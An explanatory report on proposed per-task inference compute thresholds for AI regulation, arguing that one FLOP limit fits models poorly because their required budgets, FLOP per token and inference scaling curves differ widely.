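# Per-task inference compute thresholds and why they depend on the model being run

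## What a per-task inference threshold is meant to do

A per-task inference threshold is a proposed rule that would impose a legal duty whenever an AI system uses more than a set amount of computation on a single task. The duty might be to report the run, or to test the system and keep safeguards on it. Several governments already use a related rule based on the computation used to build a model, rather than the computation used to run it. The main difficulty with a per-task threshold is that different models perform very differently with the same amount of computation, so a single threshold is likely to be too strict for some and too lax for others.

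### Operations, tokens and models

The unit of computation here is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The total number of operations matters here, not the speed (FLOP/s). These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. Each increase of one in the exponent, such as from 10^24 to 10^25, is a factor of ten, or one "order of magnitude".

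A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. It produces an answer one token at a time. Each token requires computation, generally more in a larger model, so a long answer takes more computation than a short one from the same model.

Developers build such a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text, around 15 trillion tokens for leading models (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). In post-training, developers refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the model. Inference compute is the FLOP used to run the finished model, and from here on the term means the amount for one task unless otherwise noted. Developers also run models during training, for instance to generate practice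 material, but that computation counts as training compute.

The base model is the trained model that a service or an agent runs, before anyone adds tools, prompts or extra reasoning time. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and lets it take actions, such as running code or searching the web. Much of what a user sees comes from the additions. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, separates three sources of improvement that leave the base model unchanged. "Inference gain" comes from spending more computation at run time, "systems gain" from tools and surrounding software, and "asset gain" from access to restricted things such as classified data. A threshold on inference compute measures only the first.

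### Why inference became a question for regulators

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more regulatory scrutiny. Thresholds are meant to keep regulation proportionate. US businesses below a certain revenue are exempt from some recordkeeping duties because the burden would outweigh the benefit, and an AI threshold similarly narrows attention to the few developers or systems that seem to need it. Regulators usually cannot easily measure what concerns them, so they use a proxy that is easier to measure. For AI, the concern is dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and the proxy has been training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk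 if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

That substitute worked tolerably well as long as developers improved models mainly by training bigger ones. Caputo describes how regulators came to rely on it, since performance rose fairly predictably with training compute and only a few large companies could afford the biggest runs. Then in September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. A chart in the announcement showed o1's score on a hard mathematics test rising with additional reinforcement learning. The score also rose with the amount of computation the finished model used on each problem, even though its weights (the numbers that training fixes) stayed the same.

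A legal threshold based on training compute does not capture that second kind of improvement, and neither does a safety test that developers run once at a fixed inference budget. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that such a test cannot show how a model will perform when someone later gives it a larger budget. The paper gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, well under the European threshold, yet matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. R1 shows that a model below the threshold can perform near the frontier of its time. It is weaker evidence about the effect of inference alone, because R1 had also been trained with reinforcement learning to use long reasoning, and o1 also used a lot of compute at run time.

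### A short history of the idea

Toby Ord, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, set out the regulatory argument in early 2025 in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Researchers already knew that developers could trade training compute for inference compute, and Ord cites studies of this from 2021 and 2023. He applied the idea to regulation. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, he wrote, might use 10,000 times its normal inference compute and perform like a model trained with 10^27, which would exceed every major threshold of the time even though the smaller model fell below them all. Ord offered this as an illustration, not a measurement. He also noted that the main limit is that many techniques for using more inference compute stop helping after a while, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute might not be able to use most of it.

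An obvious fix is to count inference compute as well. Ord considered this in the February paper and thought it would face serious problems. He observed that the existing thresholds try to identify dangerous objects. A threshold that includes inference would depend on how someone uses the object, which he expected to be harder to govern. He mentioned one possible compromise, which keeps the threshold in training compute but lowers it for models whose post-training equips them for heavy inference.

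The Centre for the Governance of AI published a noticeably milder revision, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, in October 2025. The February version said that extra inference "threatens to break" the approach of training-compute thresholds, while the revision says that it "complicates" their use. The revision also adds a reason for keeping the thresholds. Models trained with a great deal of compute can benefit from extra inference too, and the most capable systems are still likely to be the ones that use large amounts of compute. This means that it still matters which base model is being run, even after inference becomes cheap and plentiful.

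Others proposed different ways to account for inference. Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), recommended converting unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the training total. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests more generally that any compute measure of performance should include inference. Caparelli Piochi proposed that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can select and that dangerous-capability tests be run at that maximum. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) directly addresses regulation by inference compute. It treats this as the natural next step after training thresholds but rejects it as insufficient for advanced agents, partly because the benefit of extra inference depends heavily on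 the task's difficulty and the particular model.

None of these recommendations is just a limit on FLOP per task. Such a limit is the simplest rule that addresses Ord's worry, so it is a useful baseline that the more elaborate rules have to improve on.

### What counts as one task

A task here means one request to a model or one complete run of an agent. The threshold applies per task, rather than per company or per month, because extra capability comes from using more compute on a single problem. A service that answers a million simple questions uses a great deal of inference compute in total, but this doesn't improve any single answer. A person who uses a million times the usual compute on one problem may get an answer that nobody could get with the usual amount. Ord notes that users can tailor inference to the task, perhaps using 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on an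 easy one. He also thinks the first threat is likely to come from someone who uses a very large multiple of the usual compute on a few important tasks. An actor who wants information about chemical or biological weapons needs high performance only a few times, and such a case could easily go unnoticed in a monthly total.

AI providers already do much of the accounting for a single request. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon that all four meter tokens for each request, including the reasoning tokens a model generates before its answer. But the conversion from tokens to FLOP depends on the model.

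A task is harder to define for agents. Caparelli Piochi points out that one agentic task can involve hundreds of model calls, each with its own long stretch of reasoning, and describes a cybersecurity agent that repeatedly maps a target's weak points, tries attacks and looks up newly published vulnerabilities. Each call might use a modest amount of compute, so a rule that counted calls separately would miss most of the total. The definition therefore has to cover the whole run, but the boundary of a run is not always clear. Several parties can work on one problem in parallel, and one agent can store intermediate results for another to use later. A per-task rule would need some way to add these pieces together, and a person who wanted to avoid the rule would have a reason to keep them separate.

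### Three models and one limit

Four definitions make the main difficulty precise. A capability curve records how well one model performs on some kind of task as its per-task budget grows. A plateau is the level at which that curve stops rising, however much inference compute anyone adds. The capability of concern is the level of performance at which a regulator would want the duty to apply; choosing it is a judgement about risk that no curve can settle. The required budget is the smallest per-task inference compute at which a given model reaches the capability of concern. In symbols, if *P(m, C)* is the performance of model *m* with budget *C*, and *P\** is the capability of concern, then

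*B(m)* = the smallest *C* for which *P(m, C)* ≥ *P\**

and *B(m)* is infinite if the model's plateau lies below *P\**.

The table gives an invented example. Scores are percentages on an imaginary test of hazardous tasks, and a score of 70 marks the capability of concern. One unit of budget is the same number of FLOP for every model.

| Model | 1 unit | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units | 10,000 units | Required budget |
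|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 32 | 40 | 42 | 42 | Infinite |
| Middle | 35 | 48 | 60 | 70 | 76 | 1,000 units |
| Frontier | 58 | 70 | 80 | 86 | 88 | 10 units |

The small model improves at first but levels off at 42, so no amount of inference compute makes it dangerous in the sense that matters here. The middle model reaches that level only with 1,000 units of compute, while the frontier model needs 10.

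Suppose a legislator sets the limit at 10 units, the point at which the frontier model reaches the capability of concern. That limit also covers the middle model's runs between 10 and 1,000 units and the small model's long runs, all of which stay below that capability. Raising the limit to 1,000 units makes it right for the middle model, but it no longer covers frontier runs between 10 and 1,000 units. A limit of 100 units lets some of those frontier runs through and still stops some harmless runs of the middle model. The small model never reaches the capability of concern, so its runs above the limit are false alarms whatever the limit is.

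If *B(m)* is the required budget for model *m*, a limit *L* below *B(m)* raises false alarms and a limit above it misses dangerous runs, in both cases at budgets between *L* and *B(m)*. The rule avoids both errors only when *L* equals *B(m)*. Because the three required budgets differ, one limit cannot equal all three.

The table's numbers are made up, but the shapes of its curves are realistic. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) plotted many models' benchmark scores against the tokens they used. Returns diminished in every release period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. Real curves also differ between kinds of task, and better tools around the same base model can raise them, so a required budget applies only to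 a model with a particular set of tools on a particular kind of task. That budget also changes over time, because developers keep finding ways to use larger budgets before scores plateau.

The mismatch matters more the further apart the required budgets of real models are. If they all fell within a factor of two, a legislator could pick a number in the middle and accept the errors. If they differ by factors of a hundred or more, a limit low enough to catch the frontier model will also catch much ordinary work on weaker ones.

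The argument so far concerns only the claim that one number can serve for every model. Someone could accept the argument and still favour a single low limit because false alarms do less harm than misses. They could also reject inference thresholds altogether for Ord's reason, that governing uses is harder than governing objects. A limit adjusted to each model may not be workable either, since someone would first have to find out each model's required budget.

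## How much text a fixed number of operations buys from different models

Generating one token takes a hundred or more times as many operations in some models as in others, so the same FLOP limit allows very different amounts of text depending on the model. Anyone can calculate the number of operations per token for a model whose design is public, but outsiders can only estimate it for the leading commercial models.

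### The cost of one token

A language model consists mainly of parameters, another word for its weights. To choose the next token, the computer multiplies these parameters by numbers that represent the text so far and adds up the products. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, uses this figure for a "dense" model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in every token. If *N* is the number of parameters that take part (the active parameters) and *T* is the number of tokens, the compute *C* is roughly

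*C* ≈ 2 × *N* × *T*, so *T* ≈ *C* / (2 × *N*).

A dense model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 billion FLOP per token, so 10^15 FLOP is enough for 62,500 tokens, about the length of a short book. A model with a trillion active parameters needs 2 trillion FLOP per token, so the same budget is enough for 500 tokens, or a few paragraphs. The smaller model gets 125 times as many tokens from any compute budget.

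Whether the extra text adds capability depends on how useful each token is. If the small model has a modest chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and someone can check the answers, 125 attempts may well beat one attempt by the large model. If the problem needs knowledge or skill that the small model lacks, the extra text may add almost nothing.

The budget in this example, 10^15 FLOP, is about one second of work for one Nvidia H100 chip at full speed. Erdil puts the chip's peak rate at 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A legal threshold would presumably be much higher.

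### What changes the figure

The largest correction comes from mixture-of-experts models. These divide one part of the network, the feed-forward layers, into blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Erdil's formula is

*N*(active) = *N*(attention) + *N*(feed-forward) / *s* + *N*(unembedding),

where *s* is the number of experts divided by the number that each token uses. The attention layers relate tokens to one another and the unembedding layer turns the result into probabilities for the next token. All tokens use both, so the formula does not divide them by *s*.

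OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, for instance, has 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5.1 billion for each token. It therefore needs fewer operations per token than the 8-billion-parameter model in the example, though it is nearly fifteen times the size.

| Model | Active parameters | FLOP per token | Tokens from 10^15 FLOP | FLOP for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 8 billion parameters | 8 billion | 1.6 × 10^10 | 62,500 | 1.6 × 10^16 |
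| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 1.0 × 10^10 | 98,000 | 1.0 × 10^16 |
| Trillion active parameters | 1 trillion | 2 × 10^12 | 500 | 2 × 10^18 |

Each new token takes more operations as the text gets longer, because attention compares it with every earlier token. The 2 FLOP rule leaves this out, since it covers only multiplication by parameters. Erdil puts the extra operations at 4 × layers × width × length for each new token, where width is the total size of the lists of numbers that the model compares in each layer and length is the number of tokens already in the text. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so each earlier token adds about 2.6 million FLOP. At about 53,000 tokens, attention takes as many operations as the parameters do, so the 2 FLOP rule gives only half the true count for each new token.

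The figure of 62,500 tokens in the example is right if the small model writes many short answers. If it instead writes one continuous text, and has the shape of Llama 3 8B (32 layers and a width of 4,096), each token takes more operations than the last and the budget runs out at about 38,000 tokens. The effect on the large model's 500 tokens is negligible, so the ratio falls from 125 to about 77. Attention designs also differ. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the stored data about earlier tokens, but its attention takes four times as much arithmetic as a standard design.

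That store is the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Even with it, the model has to process the prompt once, which takes about as many operations per token as writing. A 500-token prompt would use up all the operations allowed for the trillion-parameter model before it wrote anything, and an agent that reads a large collection of documents and writes a short answer may use nearly all its compute on reading. Providers can also keep the cache for a prompt that many requests share, so that later requests skip that computation. A per-task rule would have to specify whether a task's total includes computation already done for an earlier task.

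A compute total can change greatly depending on how one counts the tokens a model reads. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) estimates 6.1 × 10^12 FLOP for a system in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model writes two answers of about 921 tokens each and a 72-billion-parameter model scores them. This estimate includes only 4 FLOP per parameter for scoring each answer, enough to process two tokens, but the scorer has to read the whole answer. At the usual 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the total would be about 2.7 × 10^14 FLOP, or 44 times as much. A developer who used the paper's method under a legal limit would report only a small part of the compute.

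Low-precision arithmetic makes each operation faster without changing the number of operations. According to Erdil, the H100's peak rate is twice as high at 8 bits as at 16. A fixed FLOP limit therefore represents less chip time as developers move to lower precision. Some 8-bit formats use integers rather than floating-point numbers, so a rule would need to cover both kinds of operation.

Speculative decoding speeds up generation but adds operations. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass, keeping those before the first rejection. This preserves the large model's output probabilities and is faster because the computer reads the large model's parameters from memory less often. The large model still has to process every proposed token, including the ones it rejects. Erdil found that large Llama models accepted between 70% and 90% of the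 tokens that smaller ones proposed. With 80% acceptance and four proposals per round, his formula gives about 2.95 usable tokens per round. If an 8-billion-parameter model drafts for a 70-billion-parameter one, each usable token then takes about 50% more FLOP than it would without drafting, although he estimates that a good setup can halve the time per token.

### Estimating the cost for closed models

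All of this assumes knowledge of the model's design. Developers of closed frontier models do not publish parameter counts and generally do not say what share of the parameters is active, so outsiders have tried to infer size from price, speed, hardware and the model's answers.

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated GPT-4o's size from its price and speed. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30. He compared these figures with a model of the cost of serving scaled-down versions of GPT-4 and concluded that GPT-4o had roughly an eighth of GPT-4's parameters, or about 200 billion, though he said this "could easily be off by a factor of 2".

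Speed is an especially rough guide to a model's size. Erdil (2025) found that the shortest achievable time per token in dense models grows roughly with the square root of the parameter count, so a factor of 2 error in speed becomes a factor of 4 error in size. A provider may also choose a slow, cheap setup for commercial reasons. Chip time is also a rough guide because chips spend part of it waiting for data, and Erdil assumes they sustain at most 70% of their advertised arithmetic rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index that compares inference hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP per second.

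Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to estimate a model's size without relying on the provider's hardware or pricing. A model has to store an obscure fact in its parameters, so the number of such facts it can recall is evidence of its size. Li put 1,400 questions to models, dropped 89 as ambiguous, and fitted a curve to the scores of 93 open models of known size. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. When Li left each open model out in turn and predicted its size from the rest, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of 2.

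The estimates are less certain for the models that matter most here. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to 4.7 trillion parameters, but the 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only two of the 93 open models are large enough to anchor the curve above a trillion parameters. The method also counts refusals as missing knowledge, which lowers the estimates for more cautious models. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus falls from 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8, and Li attributes the fall mainly to the later version's more frequent refusals.

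A more basic problem is that recall tracks total parameters much better than active ones, and the FLOP rule uses active ones. If GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters and is dense, 10^15 FLOP would generate about 100 tokens. If it instead has the same proportion of active parameters as gpt-oss-120b, the same budget would generate about 2,400. Because the total is also uncertain, an outsider cannot estimate FLOP per token to within a factor of 100. Some designs in that range are unlikely, and combining the evidence on price, speed and recall would narrow it, but probably not enough to check whether a developer had complied with a limit.

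Other recent methods do not resolve the uncertainty about model size. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gets conservative lower bounds from how well a model continues well-known texts. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) combines token probabilities with timing measurements, but its 32 test models had at most 30 billion parameters. A regulator with the power to demand the true figure from the developer would not have to estimate it.

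### FLOP, tokens and dollars as units

Neither tokens nor dollars are a neutral substitute for FLOP as the unit for the limit, though both are easier to observe. Providers already meter tokens for each request, as Ansari found, and they bill in dollars.

Dollars are the least direct measure of computation. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives list prices for 24 September 2026, at which one dollar bought about 830,000 output tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 50,000 from GPT-5.6 Sol, 33,000 from GPT-5.5 and 5,600 from GPT-5.5 Pro. Model size presumably explains part of that spread, but the last two models suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. GPT-5.5 Pro costs six times as much per token as GPT-5.5, yet the two have nearly the same score and overlapping size estimates on Li's test. Li thinks the Pro versions differ mainly in post-training and longer reasoning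 budgets. If so, the higher price may cover computation that the token count does not reflect.

Open models show this more directly because their active parameter counts are public. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host such models, found different list prices for models with similar active parameter counts. Many prices clustered around the official reference price. Someone who runs an open model on their own chips has no list price.

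A fixed dollar limit also allows better performance over time. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Part of this fall comes from models that need less computation for the same result, so a fixed FLOP limit allows better performance over time too. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins increase only what the dollar limit allows.

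Which model looks better can depend on whether they are compared at equal size or equal inference compute. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained small models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on examples from the same larger model. One version of each learned to answer directly and the other to reason at length first. At equal size, the reasoning version scored higher in 28 of 40 comparisons. But its outputs were roughly 7 to 15 times as long, and at equal inference FLOP the direct version was usually at or near the best available score. On multiple-choice programming questions, a 7-billion-parameter direct model matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model using about a tenth of the compute. Reasoning did better on open-ended questions, particularly from 7 billion parameters up.

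Models can also rank differently at equal tokens than at equal FLOP. *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared two sizes of Llemma, a mathematics model, by sampling many solutions and choosing among them. At equal FLOP, the 7-billion-parameter version beat the 34-billion-parameter one until it had sampled 128 solutions. But equal FLOP let the smaller model write nearly five times as many tokens, and its lead depended on the extra attempts, which it would lose if both models got the same number of tokens. Benchmarks that compare current models at equal token or dollar budgets may likewise rank them differently than a comparison at equal FLOP would.

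An advantage of a token limit is that it can be applied without knowing the model's size. Tokens differ somewhat between models because developers split text in different ways, but that is a small problem. The larger problem is that the same token limit allows more FLOP for models that use more FLOP per token. As the last column of the table above shows, a limit of a million tokens allows 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 × 10^18 for the trillion-parameter one.

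If the most capable models also use the most FLOPs per token, a single token limit fits different models worse than a single FLOP limit does. In the invented example earlier, the frontier and middle models' required budgets were 100 times apart in FLOPs. Suppose the frontier model uses ten times as many FLOPs per token. The budgets are then 1,000 times apart in tokens. The gap is smaller in tokens than in FLOPs only if the more capable model uses fewer FLOPs per token, which can happen when it uses a small share of its parameters at a time.

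## How extra inference raises performance, and where smaller models stop improving

A small model can write more text than a large one with the same compute, but the extra text helps only if the model has some chance of solving the problem and there is a way to pick out the right answer. When both conditions hold, the small model can beat the large one at modest compute budgets. It usually stops improving sooner, however, and the large model then overtakes it.

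### Ways to spend more compute

The simplest way to use extra inference is to ask a model the same question many times and choose among the answers. The user might test each answer, have another model score them, or take the most common one. The model can also reason for longer before it answers, or revise its drafts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* calls many separate attempts "parallel" and longer reasoning "sequential". An agent loop combines the two, because the model can retry a step that failed or build on one that worked.

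These methods improve performance by different amounts for the same FLOP, so a capability curve depends on the method as well as the model. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), researchers generated over thirty billion tokens with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters on four sets of reasoning problems. No single method was best in every case, but for a given type of model, the best result across methods kept improving as the compute budget grew. An evaluator who tries only one method may underestimate what a model can do.

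### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − *p* and fails all of *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Researchers call this quantity pass@k. To succeed with probability *q*, the model needs

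*k* = ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*) attempts, rounded up.

In a hypothetical example, a small model solves a problem in 1 of every 1,000 attempts on average, using 1 unit of compute per attempt, and a large model solves it in 3 of every 10, using 30 units per attempt. For a 90% chance of at least one success, the small model needs about 2,300 attempts, or 2,300 units, while the large model needs 7 attempts, or 210 units. The large model therefore uses about a tenth of the compute, even though each of its attempts uses 30 times as much. With 210 units, the small model would have only a 19% chance of success.

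If *p* is 0, the formula gives 0 for every *k*. No budget helps, and the model's required budget is infinite.

The break-even condition follows from the same formula. If one attempt costs *c*, reaching the target costs *c* × ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*). The target *q* contributes the same factor for both models, so it drops out of the comparison (apart from rounding). The small model is cheaper when

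|ln(1 − *p*(small))| / *c*(small) > |ln(1 − *p*(large))| / *c*(large).

When both probabilities are low, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and the condition compares the two models' chances of success per FLOP. In the example, the small model would need a success rate of about 1.2% per attempt to break even, twelve times its actual rate. It uses less compute per attempt, which would make up for a success rate 25 times lower than the large model's, but its rate is 300 times lower.

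Tasks also differ in difficulty, so putting the average value of *p* into the formula overestimates success, as Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. Suppose a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, averaged over many tasks. If every task has *p* = 0.1, 22 attempts are enough for 90% success. If half the tasks have *p* = 0.2 and the other half have *p* = 0, the average is the same, but the model can never solve more than 50% of them. Some plateaus arise because the model soon solves every task it can, and the rest of the budget goes to tasks it cannot solve.

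### Recognising the right answer

The formula counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but the user still has to find the correct one. This is easy for some tasks. Code meant to break into a server either gets in or doesn't, and a machine can test thousands of versions. A laboratory procedure may take weeks to test. The same model may therefore gain capability from a large inference budget in hacking but not in biology. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, makes a similar distinction. A small model with more thinking is most likely to outperform a better base model on hard problems with verifiable answers, while open-ended tasks may favour the better base model because the results are hard to check.

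A check that is good enough for a strong model may be useless for a weak one. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts 1% of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. The chance that this answer is correct is

*p* / (*p* + 0.01 × (1 − *p*)).

This is 98% for the large model in the example and 9% for the small model, and a bigger budget does not change either figure. To reach 90%, the small model would need a checker that accepts only about one wrong answer in 9,000.

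If nobody can check the answers, the user can sample the model many times and choose the most common answer. Wu and colleagues proved that, as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of this voting approaches the share of questions on which the correct answer is the model's single most likely answer. The gap to this limit shrinks exponentially, although slowly when two answers are nearly tied. Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over thousands of attempts is almost always wrong. Weighting each vote by a score from another model changes the limit but doesn't remove it.

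A second model can also act as judge and pick the best answer. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analysed a simplified version of this, a regression problem in which a system draws *k* predictions and a judge favours those closest to its own estimate of the truth, which may be wrong. With an accurate judge, the error keeps falling as *k* grows. If the judge is perfect and always picks the prediction it ranks highest, the error falls in proportion to 1/*k*². With a poor judge, the error is lowest at some value of *k*, and going far beyond that value increases it.

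Halder and Pehlevan found the same pattern when Llama-3-8B answered grade-school mathematics questions. The error fell to a minimum and then rose when the judge was a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model with a simple prompt, but it fell almost steadily when the judge was built to check mathematics step by step. They treat these tests as qualitative support because their theory describes a much simpler system than a language model.

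In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) used search procedures that built solutions step by step and kept the steps that a learned checker scored highest. With large budgets, the search sometimes found solutions that scored well but were wrong. Some ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. On easy questions, one of these procedures did worse as its budget grew.

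### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning has no equally simple formula, because each step depends on the earlier ones. Snell and colleagues trained a version of Google's PaLM 2-S* model to revise its previous answers. Its accuracy rose gradually with each revision and kept rising beyond the four earlier answers it had seen in training. But the model also changed about 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones, so the researchers still needed a vote or a checker to choose among the drafts.

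Small models tend to use long reasoning badly. In a comparison by Boizard and colleagues, training models to reason at length instead of answering directly raised scores on open-ended mathematics questions by about 5 percentage points for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 21 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. On general multiple-choice questions, it lowered the smallest model's score by 6 points.

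The length of the wrong answers helps explain why. Incorrect reasoning was about twice as long as correct reasoning in the smallest model and 1.5 times as long in the largest. The small models often followed dead ends or restated the problem, so they used the most compute on answers that were wrong. Boizard and colleagues also tried cutting off overlong reasoning, which saved compute but lost enough accuracy that the trade-off between the two did not improve.

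Training can also limit how much thinking time a model can use. *Parcae* (2026) describes small experimental models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, so that a user can add passes at run time. The gains levelled off near the number of passes that the developers had used in training. The measured loss, a score for prediction error, followed the curve

*L*(*T*) = *L*(∞) + *Z* × e^(−*zT*),

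where *T* is the number of passes and *Z* and *z* are fitted constants. Each extra pass removes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the floor *L*(∞). Most language models do not work this way, so the result is only suggestive for them.

### Agent loops

An agent's task may have many steps, and a failure at any one can ruin the whole run. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task only about 0.5% of the time. If failures can be detected only at the end of a run, the model needs 446 complete runs, or about 22,000 steps, for a 90% chance of at least one success.

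If a model gets immediate feedback on each step and can try it up to three times, it completes each step 99.9% of the time and finishes the task 95% of the time, using about 56 attempts on average. A weaker model that succeeds on only half its attempts can do equally well with up to ten tries per step, but it needs about 100 attempts on average. The weaker model therefore uses less compute if each of its attempts takes less than about half as much.

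This arithmetic favours small models in agent work, provided failures are visible and harmless. An agent that triggers an alarm on a network may not get another try. The small model also needs some chance of succeeding at every step, since a single step it can never do will stop it.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. A single answer with step-by-step reasoning was right 64.3% of the time. A vote over ten answers raised this to 68.7%, and accuracy levelled off at around that number of samples. Debate between copies of the model reached 70.0%. A "mixture of agents", in which some copies propose answers and others combine them, reached 71.4% with about 20 times the compute of a single answer, and was still improving. Having the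 model criticise and revise its own answer reduced accuracy below the single-answer score.

The gains were largest on questions that were hard for the model. With 15 to 20 times the compute, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard questions and from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy ones. The copies of the model could not run code or search the web, so the experiment does not show how well an agent with those tools would use the same compute.

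### Small against large at equal FLOP

The evidence that small models can outperform larger ones at equal compute goes back mainly to two papers from 2024. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, then sampled many solutions from each model and took a vote weighted by a scoring model. At low compute budgets the small models did best, because they could generate many attempts within the budget. As the budget grew, their accuracy levelled off and the larger models did better.

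Their tests of Llemma on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, show the same crossing. These are the results for 500 problems, again with weighted voting.

| Model | Solutions sampled | FLOP per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B | 32 | 1.25 × 10^14 | 43.5% |
| Llemma 34B | 8 | 1.52 × 10^14 | 41.0% |
| Llemma 7B | 256 | 1.00 × 10^15 | 45.5% |
| Llemma 34B | 64 | 1.21 × 10^15 | 46.7% |

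Eight times as many samples gave the smaller model only 2 more points, while the larger one gained almost 6. The leads are small for a test of 500 questions, so the exact crossing point is uncertain.

The FLOP figures also appear to leave out the scoring model. Wu and colleagues list the same total for a plain vote as for a weighted vote, in which a 34-billion-parameter model scores every solution. That scorer uses about five times as many FLOP to read a solution as Llemma 7B used to write it. With scoring included, 32 solutions from the 7B model would take roughly 7 × 10^14 FLOP and 8 solutions from the 34B model about 3 × 10^14, so the small model would no longer use less compute. The plain vote is a fairer comparison because it needs no scoring. With a plain vote at the lower compute level in the table, the small model led by about 1 point on MATH (41.0% to 39.9%) and trailed by about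 4 on GSM8K (80.0% to 84.3%).

Wu and colleagues also fitted an equation to the Pythia results, which links a budget to the best model size for it:

log10 *C* = 1.19 × log10 *N* + 2.03.

Here *C* is FLOP per question and *N* is the number of parameters, counted individually rather than in billions. As a check on the units, the equation gives best sizes of about 0.5, 2.7 and 15 billion parameters for the three budgets the researchers highlighted (2^41, 2^44 and 2^47 FLOP), which is close to the range of models they tested. It gives a budget of about 6 × 10^13 FLOP for 7 billion parameters and about 4 × 10^14 for 34 billion. Those budgets are enough for about 24 and 33 solutions, respectively, of the length the Llemma models produced on GSM8K.

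This equation is not a sound basis for setting a limit for a current model. The largest Pythia model had 12 billion parameters, so even the figure for 34 billion is an extrapolation. The fit also comes from one old family of models, one easy set of problems and one way of choosing answers. It does not carry over well even to the paper's own tests on MATH, where Llemma 7B outperformed the 34B model up to about 5 × 10^14 FLOP, a budget for which the equation gives an optimal size of about 44 billion parameters.

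Snell and colleagues compared PaLM 2-S* with a model about 14 times larger. They sorted 500 MATH questions into five groups by how often the small model solved each one in 2,048 tries. The small model got extra inference, while the large one gave a single answer. The small model generally won on easy and medium questions, and the large model often won on hard ones. No method made much progress in the hardest group, because the formula's *p* was too close to 0 for extra attempts to matter.

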